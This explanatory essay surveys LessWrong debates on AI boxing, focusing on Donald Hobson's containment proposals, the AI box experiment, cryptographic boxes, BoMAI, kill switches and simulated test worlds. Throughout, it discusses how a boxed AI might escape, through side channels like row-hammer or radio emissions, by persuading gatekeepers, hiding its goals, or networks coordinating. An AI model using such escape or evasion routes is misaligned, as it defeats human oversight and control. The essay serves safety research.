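# Donald Hobson on AI boxing: his containment proposals and the LessWrong debates about them

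## What AI boxing is and how LessWrong came to argue about it

AI boxing means isolating a powerful AI so that it can act on the world only through a few channels that people have chosen. In the usual picture, the AI runs on a computer with no network connection, and one person, the gatekeeper, talks to it through a text terminal and can release it. The terminal is the AI's intended output channel. Advocates of boxing hope to get useful work out of an AI without first knowing whether its goals are safe. Much of the debate about this took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, where Donald Hobson, a mathematician by training, has proposed several containment ideas.

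The EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, has a short entry titled *AI boxing* that classes boxing as a "capability control method". Such methods limit what an AI can do without changing what it wants. A box therefore has to contain the AI even if it is hostile, and most of the dispute stems from that requirement.

LessWrong's wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* separates two problems: stopping the AI from acting on the world through routes nobody meant to give it, and stopping it from persuading people to let it out. A design can do well on one and fail completely on the other. For example, any running computer gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation. These are possible side channels, which are physical or software routes for information or influence that the designers did not intend. A stubborn gatekeeper does nothing to close them, and even perfect shielding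 doesn't help if the AI's messages persuade the gatekeeper to let it out.

### The AI box experiment

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports, wrote a web page describing a game that tests whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. The page opens with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single line to its programmers. The other replies that a smarter-than-human AI would talk its way out, the first insists that he could always say no, and they agree to test it. In the game, two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him a small sum.

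Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20. Those games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Afterwards he wrote a fuller protocol:

- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides on release. Tricking him into typing "You are out" does not count.
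- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but he may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test inside the fiction. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and it works.
- Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the outcome, unless both agree.

Some of these rules favor the gatekeeper and others favor the AI. A gatekeeper who accepts blueprints for a nanomanufacturing device, or grants an internet connection that can only request pages, has not lost under the protocol, although a real AI could probably escape by either route. But the game also gives one person sole authority over release and forbids him to consult friends, walk away or wipe the hardware during the minimum time. A sensible laboratory would not restrict itself in these ways. Yudkowsky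 left others to run variants that would remove some of these advantages, such as a committee of gatekeepers or a judge who decides whether the AI has escaped through a Trojan horse gift.

LessWrong records five trials by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and reports that both men often, but not always, persuaded gatekeepers to let them out. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, whereas Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit. *AI-Box Experiment*, a page on a small personal website, lists three wins for the AI and two for the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games, but it is a weak source for such a widely repeated result. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013. In September he reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and later that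 month he lost two more games. He also found Yudkowsky's rules inadequate and wrote amendments.

Yudkowsky used these games to challenge a narrow claim, that a determined person can always refuse, and he accepted only opponents who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Even one release is some evidence against that claim, especially since the persuader was human. The games cannot show how often gatekeepers would fail, because the samples are small, the players selected themselves or, for all an outsider can tell, were friends of boxing's critics, and nobody's life depended on the outcome. It is hard to say whether a gatekeeper would do better or worse with real stakes. One who feared for the world might refuse more firmly, but a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would also argue better than Yudkowsky.

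The secrecy also makes it harder to learn from the result. Yudkowsky defended it by saying that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would never have fallen for that argument. That is a reasonable concern, but without the transcript nobody can check whether the winning argument would work outside a game. For instance, a player might give in because a loss would make good publicity for AI safety, which no real AI could use. The secrecy also prevents anyone from training gatekeepers against the argument. Hal Finney, a reader of the page, suggested a partial remedy in which third parties would question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that outsiders could judge how firm he was. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

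### How much a boxed mind could infer

A natural response to the persuasion problem is to withhold information from the AI, since it can hardly manipulate people or physics if it knows nothing about them. Yudkowsky argued against this idea in *That Alien Message*, a short story with an essay inside it, published in May 2008.

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star per second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People read the flickers as binary digits. They notice that each group of 32 bits closely resembles the group before it, and that the whole pattern roughly repeats from the 16,385th bit, after 512 such groups, which suggests that the bits form rows in a grid. When the flickering stops after about a month and a half, people have 256 rows, or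 4,194,304 bits.

The next grid arrives ten years later. By then two theories of the first one remain, a projection from a five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule). The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to favour the projection. The third grid adds information about acceleration and forces people to revise the physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who are running Earth as a simulation. Humanity hides its abilities, learns its captors' psychology, persuades them to grant internet access and gets an unwitting accomplice to mix the contents of some vials, which produces nanomachines. Humanity escapes three alien days after the first conversation, which is half a billion years on Earth.

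In the story, humanity stands for the boxed AI and the aliens for its gatekeepers. In the essay's famous example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Yudkowsky agrees with the objection that finite data must limit what anyone can deduce, and says that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability still spread over the remaining hypotheses. Even so, thirty-two bits, a single group in the story's grid, could in principle narrow the possibilities by a factor of about four billion.

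That bound is an upper limit, and the ideal reasoner that approaches it would need infinite computing power to search every computable hypothesis. The story does not settle how close a machine could come, since the humans in it have a planet of physicists and a decade to study each frame. Yudkowsky also writes that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come remotely close to using its data efficiently. The argument seriously weakens the belief that a small amount of data guarantees ignorance, but the claim about the apple is much more speculative, and LessWrong readers were still examining it in 2023.

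### Running an AI under encryption

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took the opposite approach in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, posted in December 2010. He would give the AI unlimited information about the world and control only its output. An AI was then called "unfriendly" if its goals did not include human welfare. Christiano imagined one, called Hal, that was clever enough to design a friendly successor. He also assumed that researchers had an automatic test that could certify some AIs as friendly.

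Keeping human readers away from Hal's output removes the danger of persuasion, but Hal still needs a computer, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with the radiation and heat from one. His answer was fully homomorphic encryption, a kind of encryption that permits calculation on data without unlocking it. Write E(x) for the encrypted form of x. Anyone with the public key can turn E(x) into E(f(x)) for any program f, but only the holder of the secret key can read the result. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that such a scheme exists, provided a certain mathematical problem about lattices is too hard for computers to solve. The procedure then runs as follows:

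1. The operators encrypt Hal and run it in encrypted form, far from the secret key.
2. Hal writes its proposed successor to an output channel whose contents remain encrypted.
3. The operators destroy Hal, apply the friendliness test under encryption and decrypt one bit, pass or fail.
4. If the answer is fail, they stop. If it is pass, they run the successor under encryption and decrypt only its output.

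The security argument is a proof by contradiction. If Hal's encrypted run had an effect on the outside world that a feasible computation could detect, an observer could tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the scheme is secure, Hal has no such effect. The operators' use of the secret key is less secure, because calculations with the key may leak traces of it as radiation, and a powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover them. Christiano suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer or, for the very cautious, shredding the key. He also conceded that the known schemes were very inefficient.

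Neither of Yudkowsky's arguments bears much on this design, because it doesn't depend on limiting what Hal infers from its data, and Hal has no gatekeeper to persuade. Its safety depends instead on the friendliness test, which the first commenters questioned. One thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly while still being unable to build a friendly one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so Hal could supply the proof along with the successor. He accepted that stating friendliness in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem, and he called the test, rather than the quarantine, the weak point of his scheme.

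In a later edit, he suggested a more modest use, in which people ask the boxed AI for the answer to a problem with a single, checkable solution and look at the output only if it passes the check. If several solutions would pass, the AI regains some influence by choosing among them. With eight acceptable answers, for instance, it has three bits of influence. This is a neat way to think about output channels in general, because it ties the risk to the AI's freedom of choice rather than the length of the message.

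People have continued to disagree about whether the idea can work. Lysandre Terrisse announced a plan for such a box in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (December 2023), and five months later published a post about disproving and partly repairing an encryption scheme of that kind. In August 2024 Bart Jaworski argued against the whole approach in *FHE can't save us* (FHE stands for fully homomorphic encryption).

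### The wiki's verdict, and Hobson

LessWrong's wiki entry on boxing defines the term and says that a box will probably not hold an AGI in the long run. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The entry dates from an edit of 12 September 2020, and the same wording appears on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical research. The main reason given is that a superintelligence could persuade someone, most likely its human contact, to free it. More speculatively, it might exploit unknown physics or threaten to torture simulated copies of the gatekeeper. The entry also says that boxing may add some safety, and whether such a stopgap is worth having became a separate dispute.

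The verdict is a useful record of opinion in one community, but its main reason applies to boxes with a person at the terminal and has little bearing on a design like Christiano's, in which nobody reads what the hostile AI writes. Some contributors disagreed outright, and in December 2022 one of them posted that he had come to think boxing was surprisingly easy.

Donald Hobson came to these questions from mathematics. His LessWrong profile lists a master's degree from Cambridge and postgraduate study at Edinburgh, and his posts cover logic, neural networks and decision theory. His ideas about isolation appear in shorter pieces, and none of the twenty posts he published between April 2022 and February 2025 has boxing in its title. In his shortform, a running page of brief notes, Hobson suggests letting an AI act only through channels that people built to carry its influence, discusses a shutdown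 rule for an AI with an easy task in "a fairly secure box", and describes a tripwire that compares copies of an AI with different beliefs about a door's password. In a comment collected in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, he proposes sandboxing several differently trained networks, running each in a restricted computing environment cut off from the others.

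## Isolating the machine: Hobson's setups and what they assume about hardware

An engineer building a conventional box removes the network connection, shields the case against radio signals and closes whatever other routes she can think of, but any route she misses stays open. Hobson has suggested the opposite default: "Only run optimization power through channels that have been optimized to convey it." Optimization power is the ability to steer the world toward a chosen outcome. He pictured it flowing like water through pipes without escaping at the leaks, and called the suggestion a crazy idea.

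### Channels that people meant to build

Hobson's example is an AI that controls a robot body. The AI is allowed to act through the wires and motors, because engineers deliberately made those parts good at carrying its commands. It is not allowed to use row-hammer, a fault in some memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells can change the contents of neighboring rows. A motor and a faulty chip can both carry the AI's influence, so the rule distinguishes them by whether engineers designed them to do so.

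The hardware could therefore have many unintended routes, provided the AI never used them, whereas a conventional box must have none. But the rule doesn't repair the memory chip, so it would probably have to work inside the AI's planning, for example by discarding any plan that depends on the fault. That makes it more a limit on what the AI is willing to do than a physical barrier, and it is hard to see how it would restrain an AI that was already hostile.

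A LessWrong user called TekhneMakre raised three objections:

- Nobody has said how to detect that something "is optimized to convey optimization", or what counts as a channel.
- Humans are far from the only optimizers. Evolution has optimized viruses, so the rule as worded seems to let an AI turn one into a weapon. Limiting the rule to things that humans optimized would help, but TekhneMakre thought that condition much harder to specify.
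- It is unclear what "running" optimization through a channel means. A nuclear bomb sends a shockwave through the air, and the rule has to classify that somehow. TekhneMakre found both answers awkward. One leaves a great deal of ordinary cause and effect out of account, and the other makes it hard to see how an AI that obeyed the rule could do anything pivotal, meaning important enough to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

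On viruses, Hobson replied that evolution had optimized them to spread, not to kill everyone. He saw modifying a virus as further work on an optimized object, which he distinguished from sending influence through an optimized channel. TekhneMakre answered that a virus's ability to enter a cell and take over its machinery is itself a channel, since natural selection on the virus acts through it. This seems right as a criticism of the original wording. Hobson later relied on human intent instead, saying that the AI could use a biological process only if a person had deliberately built a channel into that process, and that the AI could not invent a DNA printer for itself.

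Hobson said that whether the shockwave counted would depend on why the AI wanted it, but he had only "a fuzzy intuition" that gave clear answers in some cases and none in many others. He was trying to turn the intuition into formal mathematics, and said he would probably describe the result if he succeeded, unless it seemed dangerous to publish. He wanted a concept of "optimization here" as solid as the existing concept of "information here".

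The comparison with information shows how much is missing. If X is the signal an AI chooses and Y is what someone outside can observe, information theory measures the connection between them as

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where p(x,y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the AI picks one of two equally likely signals and the observer always sees which, the answer is one bit. If what the observer sees does not depend on the choice, the answer is zero. The formula works for any physical route and needs no opinion about what a designer wanted. For the same reason, it cannot tell a motor cable from a faulty memory chip when both carry one bit. Hobson needs a quantity that can, and without one his rule gives an engineer nothing to measure.

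### When approved links join up

Hobson thought the rule had a bigger flaw than the one about viruses. Different people might each build a channel that satisfies the rule, one from A to B, another from B to C, and so on, until the AI has a route from A to Z "that no human wants and no human knows exists".

His own example starts with a person who decides to give the AI internet access so it can look things up. Suppose a machine shop has put its order form online so customers can submit designs, and one of its engineers has connected the form to the cutting machines so orders can run overnight without staff. Each of them meant to build a channel that carries instructions, but none of them considered that together these channels would give the AI a way to manufacture objects.

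The number of such routes grows quickly. Three links in a row connect four points and create six forward routes, only three of which anyone approved. A chain from A to Z has 25 approved links and 325 forward routes, 300 of which arise only from joining links. Real networks also branch, which makes the count much larger.

An obvious fix is to require that somebody intended the whole route from the AI to its final effect. This would rule out the machine shop, but also most of what makes internet access useful, since nobody can list in advance every page an AI might need or everything that might happen after it fills in a form. A looser rule could allow any route that people would approve of if they knew about it. But to apply that rule, the AI would need a good model of what people want, which advocates of boxing had hoped to do without.

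### Keeping several models apart

Hobson's advice about running several AIs together is more conventional. It came up in a discussion of a system for writing research papers on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. A language model would generate theorems and a separate program would prove them. One suggestion was to have a randomly chosen model supply each token (a short piece of text, which language models produce one at a time), presumably so that no single model could control the paper.

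Hobson said that operators using this trick should start each network from different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts), using a quantum source of randomness. They should also vary the layer sizes and training data slightly, and sandbox the networks from each other. The variety makes it less likely that all the networks will end up with the same hidden goal, and the sandboxes are meant to stop them from coordinating.

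A sandbox is usually a software boundary, so it is only as secure as the hardware it runs on. Two models that share memory chips might influence each other through a fault like row-hammer. Running them on separate machines would prevent this, at some extra cost. The paper they are writing would still connect them, because each model has to read what the others have written to continue it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a completely free choice of one token could carry about 15.6 bits to the next model. Having to write sensible mathematics would greatly reduce this amount, but not to zero.

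Hobson also asked which component was more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer, a learned process inside a network that pursues its own goals. A user called Razied answered that it was the language model. If prompted for a paper dated 2045, the model might predict that only an AI could have written it by then, and so imitate an AI with bad goals. Hobson thought that a model trained on nothing later than 2023 might instead treat any text dated in the future as fiction. In either case, the danger is in the paper that people asked for, so better isolation would not remove it. Hobson wanted the system to supply a formal proof alongside a readable one, with a person checking at least the statement of the theorem.

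### A kill switch for every device

Hobson's bluntest defense of boxing is in *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, which he posted in September 2024. He was answering a proposal by Erland Wittkotter and Roman Yampolskiy for a switch that could shut down a superintelligence on every computer in the world. Wittkotter runs research at the company ASI Safety Lab (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Their companion paper, *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), described the hardware that such a switch would need.

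They start from the assumption that an escaped superintelligence could be inside anything digital and could rewrite any software. It could therefore steal any encryption key that an ordinary processor handles. Yampolskiy himself had published a proof that nobody can control a self-modifying superintelligence, and another group had published one that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that both proofs concern safety features in the AI's own code, and do not apply to safeguards in its surroundings. They put their safeguards in separate hardware:

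- **Key-Safes** store encryption keys and never reveal them in readable form. This applies even to public keys, which present systems publish openly. Separate units do the encrypting and decrypting, and each chip's microscopic irregularities, which nobody can copy, help to protect its keys.
- **Watchdogs** are small processors on the data bus, the connection between a component such as a disk drive and the main processor. One lets a program load only if its digital fingerprint matches an approved version. Others guard files and network traffic, and another freezes the main processor for about a millisecond to inspect its memory.
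- **Kill-signal receivers** on every device would respond to a global command by making the AI's stored code and data inaccessible, returning the device to its user and keeping the AI from coming back. Cutting the power is not enough, because the AI could restart from a drive.

All of this depends on strong claims about hardware. The data bus must be the only path between a component and the main processor, so that no software can get around the watchdog. The watchdog must keep instructions and data on physically separate paths, so that nothing it reads can turn into a command. The chips must also leave the factory without backdoors, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy recommend open designs that many experts can inspect. Row-hammer, a physical effect that does not appear on a chip's wiring diagram, is a reason to be cautious about the claim that a path is the only one.

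Hobson spends little time on these details. Much of his argument is that only a "hypercompetent civilization" could coordinate to install such hardware everywhere, and that such a civilization would not have let a dangerous AI loose on the internet. He also argues that a superintelligence would hide until it had nothing to fear from discovery, so people would not know when to press the switch. Search drones that could hunt down infected computers would also be useful to the AI. A disconnected hard drive cannot erase itself in response to a radio signal, because erasing it takes energy. Data can also survive on paper, in someone's memory, or in a forgotten solar-powered gadget that a farmer once used to count sheep.

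Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede that older devices and storage media are a problem, and want laws that would allow any device without the kill feature to be destroyed in an emergency. They also say the safeguards should overlap, so that no single one has to be perfect. These are fair replies to a complaint about imperfect coverage, but they do not address the sheep counter, which nobody can destroy because it has been forgotten.

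Hobson's more basic objection to Key-Safes is that encryption protects a message only between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it. The people at either end can still be deceived, and a thief could steal a whole device with its Key-Safe still working. So a Key-Safe could work as promised and still authenticate the wrong order. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would forbid a superintelligence to talk to people without supervision, but that would help only if someone could enforce the ban on an AI that had already escaped.

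Wittkotter and Yampolskiy had cited Yudkowsky as showing that a superintelligence could get past many constraints like ordinary boxing. Hobson thinks they have given up the easier defence. He describes boxing as "a battlefield heavily skewed towards the defender", because complexity is the enemy of security and the whole world is bound to be more complex than a single box, even a carelessly built one. Elsewhere, he has estimated that a self-replicating AI that was good at hacking could seize more than 90% of the internet's computing power.

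As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each safeguard independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The chance that all 100 safeguards in a box hold is then 99.99%. For ten million devices with one safeguard each, the chance that all hold is about 1 in 22,000. Real failures are not independent, since devices of the same model share flaws and an intelligent opponent looks for the weakest safeguard, but the comparison still heavily favors the box.

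Even if a box is far easier to defend than a planet, it may still be too weak to hold a superintelligence. The point about deceived people also applies to a box's gatekeeper, although a laboratory can choose and train one person, which nobody can do with the public. If Hobson is right about scale, it may make more sense to use a watchdog inside a box. A laboratory could put one on the data bus of a single machine without any treaty and physically destroy every drive in the room afterwards.

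Watchdogs also depend on somebody recognizing trouble. In a 2025 comment about whether people could spot a harmful plan by reading an AI's internal simulation of its consequences, Hobson imagined a very favorable case: a perfect physical simulation, with virtual cameras and microphones that people can place anywhere and a headset for walking around inside. Even then, subtle harms could go unnoticed because nobody can watch the whole world. The AI might also consider too many plans for anyone to check. In the worst case, the whole AI would run under the kind of encryption that Christiano wanted to put around an AI for protection, and its overseers could not read anything.

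### A sealed room

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is an example of a carefully designed box. BoMAI is a learning program that tries to maximize its reward within a single episode. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Any power it gained over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase that episode's reward. The design's mathematical guarantee is that BoMAI becomes indifferent to such power in the limit, after enough learning, so the guarantee doesn't cover the early stages.

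Hobson sketched an elaborate room in a LessWrong discussion. The operator sits in a glass box, and a vacuum separates it from an inner concrete wall that contains the computer and its power supply. The operator enters data by blocking laser beams and reads a screen across the vacuum. A second vacuum and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals, lie outside the concrete. A cap on the power supply limits how much noise the computer can make, and the only cooling might be some ice on the floor.

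One reader admired the engineering but would not trust the room to contain a superintelligence, because unknown channels might remain. A channel can be dangerous even without a listener, since it might move matter or connect with another channel. Hobson answered that other ways of sending information were unlikely to be physically possible, and that an isolated person or computer was quite unlikely to produce them. The reader replied that any proof of physical impossibility holds only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligence would probably understand physics better than people do. Hobson agreed that he could offer only a probability, but he put it very high for a person or computer with a reasonable limit on energy and power.

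For ordinary leaks, the designer seems to have the better case. The title of an October 2022 LessWrong post warns that ordinary CPUs can work as radio transmitters. A designer who didn't know this would still have blocked much of the signal by using a Faraday cage, because shielding works against a whole class of signals, whatever produces them. A power cap is similarly general. Neither measure offers any assurance against undiscovered physics, and it is hard to say how much weight that possibility deserves.

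BoMAI relies on the room to keep it indifferent to outside power. If a hidden channel let the program affect the world and receive the results before the operator left and the episode ended, it would have a reason to seek that power. Hobson has raised two general problems with AIs that care only about a limited period, and both seem relevant here, although he was not writing about BoMAI. Such an AI has no reason to give the same limit to any successor it builds, so a program that got out of the room might have much longer-term goals. An AI that is unsure what time it is will also keep acting in case its clock is wrong. Ending the episode when a door opens, rather than at a set time, probably helps with the second problem, as long as the AI is certain that the door has opened.

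The skeptical reader conceded that the walls do not have to be perfect if manipulating the operator is easier than getting through them, because a program that pursues only reward within the episode will manipulate the operator instead.

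## Whether boxing can be more than a stopgap

A box that lets nothing out is useless, because nobody can learn anything from the AI inside it. But each answer influences the people who act on it. An AI that answers one yes-or-no question chooses between two messages. Over twenty such questions, it chooses among 2²⁰, or about a million, enough to single out one resident of a large city.

A bit count limits how much an AI can choose, but it doesn't show whether an answer is safe to act on. If the operators ask whether a new AI is safe to release, the reply is a single bit, and a false "yes" could be disastrous. The prime factors of a 600-digit number, listed in order, take about 2,000 bits, but they are the kind of single, checkable solution that Christiano suggested asking for. So the danger depends heavily on what people will do with an answer and how well they can check it first.

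### Answers that people can check

Hobson's advice to vary the networks in the paper-writing system helps only if a harmful minority of them cannot spoil the result. If each of five networks had an independent 10% chance of having a hidden harmful goal, the chance that all five did would be 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one did would be about 41%. Networks trained on nearly the same data may also develop harmful goals together, in which case the chance that all five have one would be far higher.

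The formal proof Hobson asked for would spell out every step in a language that a simple program can verify, so nobody would have to find the argument convincing. The program cannot check whether the theorem is the one people needed, which is presumably why he wanted a person to read at least the theorem's statement. For example, a theorem that an AI will always shut down when its switch is pressed might be true only because the definitions exclude disconnected switches. The readable proof may help mathematicians learn from the result, but it also exposes a human reader to pages of text that the AI chose. A laboratory that only needs to know whether the theorem is true could leave it unread.

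Hobson's view of persuasion gives some support to mechanical checking. Skeptics doubted that great intelligence would make an AI much better at social manipulation, since even a clever adult struggles to talk a dog out of a bone. Hobson replied that nobody can argue a rock into anything either, however smart they are, because only something with enough complex structure can be convinced. By that reasoning, a small proof checker should be much harder to manipulate than a mathematician. It could still have a bug that a hostile AI might exploit, but programmers can check a short program for bugs more thoroughly than anyone can check a person for weaknesses.

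Operators also need the AI to give them its best answer. In the same discussion, Razied thought the language model would be unlikely to write a correct alignment proof, because its training data showed that nobody had solved the problem. Hobson replied that a model with a 50% chance of answering such a prompt with an alignment paper would lose at most one bit of predictive accuracy each time the real text was something else. Giving half the probability to the paper halves what is left for the real text, and −log₂(½) = 1. Training would therefore discourage the useful answer only slightly. The same calculation applies to harmful answers, so a network with a hidden goal could insert a long message of its own for the same small penalty, provided that such prompts were rare in training.

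In 2025, Hobson described a tool that might avoid much of this trouble: an extremely fast program for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Combined with a proof checker, it could prove mathematical statements, and combined with an airflow simulator, it could design efficient aerofoils. Many aerofoils would pass the simulator's test, and the program could choose any of them. That freedom is dangerous only if the program has some other goal that the choice could serve, and a plain search program has no goals beyond satisfying the formula. A general AI might have such goals, so people would need to know why it chose one acceptable aerofoil over another.

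### Reading the AI's own predictions

Operators might also try to catch a harmful plan before it produces any output. Hobson expects that before a smart AI does something competently harmful, rather than flailing at random, it will contain a fairly detailed simulation of the result. In principle, people could read the simulation and shut the AI down. But he doubts that anyone could check or understand so much material, and he adds that the AI may already have taken some harmful action to stop them.

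That reason cannot explain how the trouble starts, because an earlier competent action would have had its own simulation, which the overseers must have missed or misunderstood. Still, it means a single oversight could permanently disable the method.

He also warned that predicting a future infohazard (information that is harmful for people to know) exposes whoever reads the prediction to it now. If the AI predicts that somebody will invent a terrible weapon and its simulation includes a working design, an overseer who reads the simulation gets the design. Inspecting the AI's thoughts is therefore another output channel, and it may carry far more information than the answers the operators asked for.

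Some people hope to put simulated researchers inside the box. In a discussion about simulated test worlds, one participant argued that anyone who could simulate human-level minds with humanlike preferences could "just win outright", for example by having them spend thousands of subjective years on AI safety. Hobson disagreed, arguing that if the simulation is perfectly realistic, the simulated people might make the same mistakes as real ones and build an unfriendly superintelligence of their own.

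The extra time makes a solution more likely, but it also gives the simulated researchers more chances to cause a disaster. If the risk were 0.1% in each simulated year, they would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years without one. After a disaster, the people outside would have to contain a superintelligence they never meant to build, and it might be impersonating the researchers whose report they were waiting for.

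### What the extra time is worth

If none of these checks is reliable, boxing may still delay a disaster while people look for something better. Hobson wrote in 2025 that alignment is probably solvable but not yet solved, so almost any argument that it will fail depends on the programmers not having "a giant breakthrough at the last minute". This is also a reason to value delay, since more time makes a breakthrough more likely.

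He doesn't seem to expect much from a short delay, though. One discussion concerned a hypothetical company that was sure it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow an adviser's plan, but would accept a delay of no more than three months. Hobson said he would first ask how the company intended to build AGI, in case the answer gave him an idea. If it didn't, he advised sabotage, including electric shocks big enough to set the data center on fire and a free bar for the programmers. He was joking, but apparently on the assumption that three months of ordinary safety work would probably not be enough.

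*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a post from August 2022 by a team training under the alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out a procedure for using the time. The team defines a box as a collection of failsafes and proposes to compare the scientific benefit of each bit that leaves it with the risk that the AI will use that bit to manipulate someone. The researchers would run the most informative tests per bit first:

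1. They train the AI in a secure box and run automated tests that report something like a percentage. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits.
2. They run experiments that produce more output, looking for specific signs of bad behavior.
3. They use coarse interpretability tools, which are methods for examining what a network is computing, to get a rough idea of its goals.
4. They use finer tools to look for deception.

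If the AI fails at any stage, the team retrains or shelves it. If it passes, they can deploy it or repeat the tests, and they strongly recommend repeating them until alignment science has a breakthrough. They would skip any test whose risk per bit is greater than its expected benefit. Surprisingly, this means that a project testing a very capable model should remove an interpretability tool or a researcher rather than add one, unless the benefit is high enough.

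To show that researchers are a weak point, the team cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot. He came to see it as "a sweet kid", shared confidential information about it, invited a lawyer to represent it and lost his job. LaMDA probably had no plan to manipulate him. As evidence that a conversation can lead someone to break an employer's rules, his case is better than a role-playing game because he had a career at stake. But one case cannot show how often trained staff would fail. To measure that, the team proposed a contest that adds scientific questions to the AI box experiment. A human player would score points for correct answers and lose many if the AI player escaped, and the average score could be used to compare different boxes.

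They conceded that bits are a crude unit, since the same message is less risky when people have time to study it. They also thought some boxes might be both informative and secure against even the most intelligent AI, such as one where the AI answers only multiple-choice questions and many experts patiently check each answer. This is one of the few clear claims in the debate that a box could be more than a stopgap. Its serious weakness is that experts can check an answer only if they have some way to recognize a good one. On questions far beyond them, they might be able to do little more than compare the AI's answers with one another.

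Most of the post treats boxing as temporary. The team assumed that an AI would eventually leave the box, either by escaping or because overconfident managers or competition forced its release.

### Wentworth's doubts and the simulated test world

In the comments, Wentworth said that people would "still probably put it in a box", but that the real aim should be to avoid building anything that needs one. He estimated that if a decently capable, unfriendly AGI were already running, a box might double humanity's tiny chance of survival. He thought that gain would not justify effort that could go to something more promising.

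The value of doubling the odds depends on epsilon, the starting probability. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% would hardly justify a large research program, but going from 20% to 40% would be one of the best results anyone could hope for. Wentworth's argument rests mostly on his pessimism about the starting point, and he gives little independent reason in the comment to think that a box could only double the odds.

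Another of his arguments does not depend on such a low number. Engineers usually improve a design by testing it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If they cannot recognize a problem from the AI's behavior, repeating the tests will not fix it, however safe the tests are. One of Hobson's remarks about language models shows how this can happen. If news outlets publish ten nearly identical articles about each event and a researcher sets aside a random tenth of the articles for testing, almost every test article will have a close match in the training data. The model can pass even if it is hopeless at predicting new events. A boxed AI could pass its safety tests for a similar reason and then behave differently outside, where it would meet situations unlike any in the tests.

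Jacob Cannell, who published *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* the following month, argued with Wentworth at length. A simbox is a simulated world whose inhabitants do not know they are in a simulation. Cannell called it essential, arguing that an AI cannot deceive testers if it doesn't believe they exist. He compared it to a wind tunnel, where engineers can safely find out how an aircraft fails. Another commenter objected that an aircraft that fails in a wind tunnel does not escape and crash outside. Cannell replied that containment was trivial for an AI raised entirely inside a simulation, even a cartoon or text world, because it would learn only about that world from its senses.

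*That Alien Message* describes a civilization that escapes from such a simulation, but its people had advantages that an early AGI might lack. A more practical problem is that an AI that knows only a cartoon world cannot do much research on real diseases. To get useful answers, people would have to teach it about reality, and each lesson would weaken the isolation that Cannell relied on. His proposal therefore makes more sense for testing a design than for using the finished AI. Cannell said that the simbox makes safe repetition possible but does not solve alignment.

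The LessWrong user Noosphere89 made a still more confident claim in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (December 2022). He thought that better sandboxes, built on something like WebAssembly (a format for running programs in a restricted environment), could reduce to zero the probability of an AI learning through side channels anything that people had left out of its data. An AI whose data contained no virology would then never learn any, and he expected no loss of performance. Zero is a very strong claim for any software, and even if he is right about what gets in, he says little about what an AI could do to people with the knowledge they had given it.

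### Several barriers and a limited number of uses

In the same comments, another participant thought it probably impossible to contain a godlike AI, but saw merit in trying to box one near human level. He wrote that he still used a password even though the world's best cybercriminal could probably get into his bank account. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) develops this intermediate position in much more detail, using nuclear power plants as a model. He arranges more than 50 safety measures in four levels: safe design, limits on the AI's capabilities with alarms for betrayal, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort ways of stopping an AI that has escaped.

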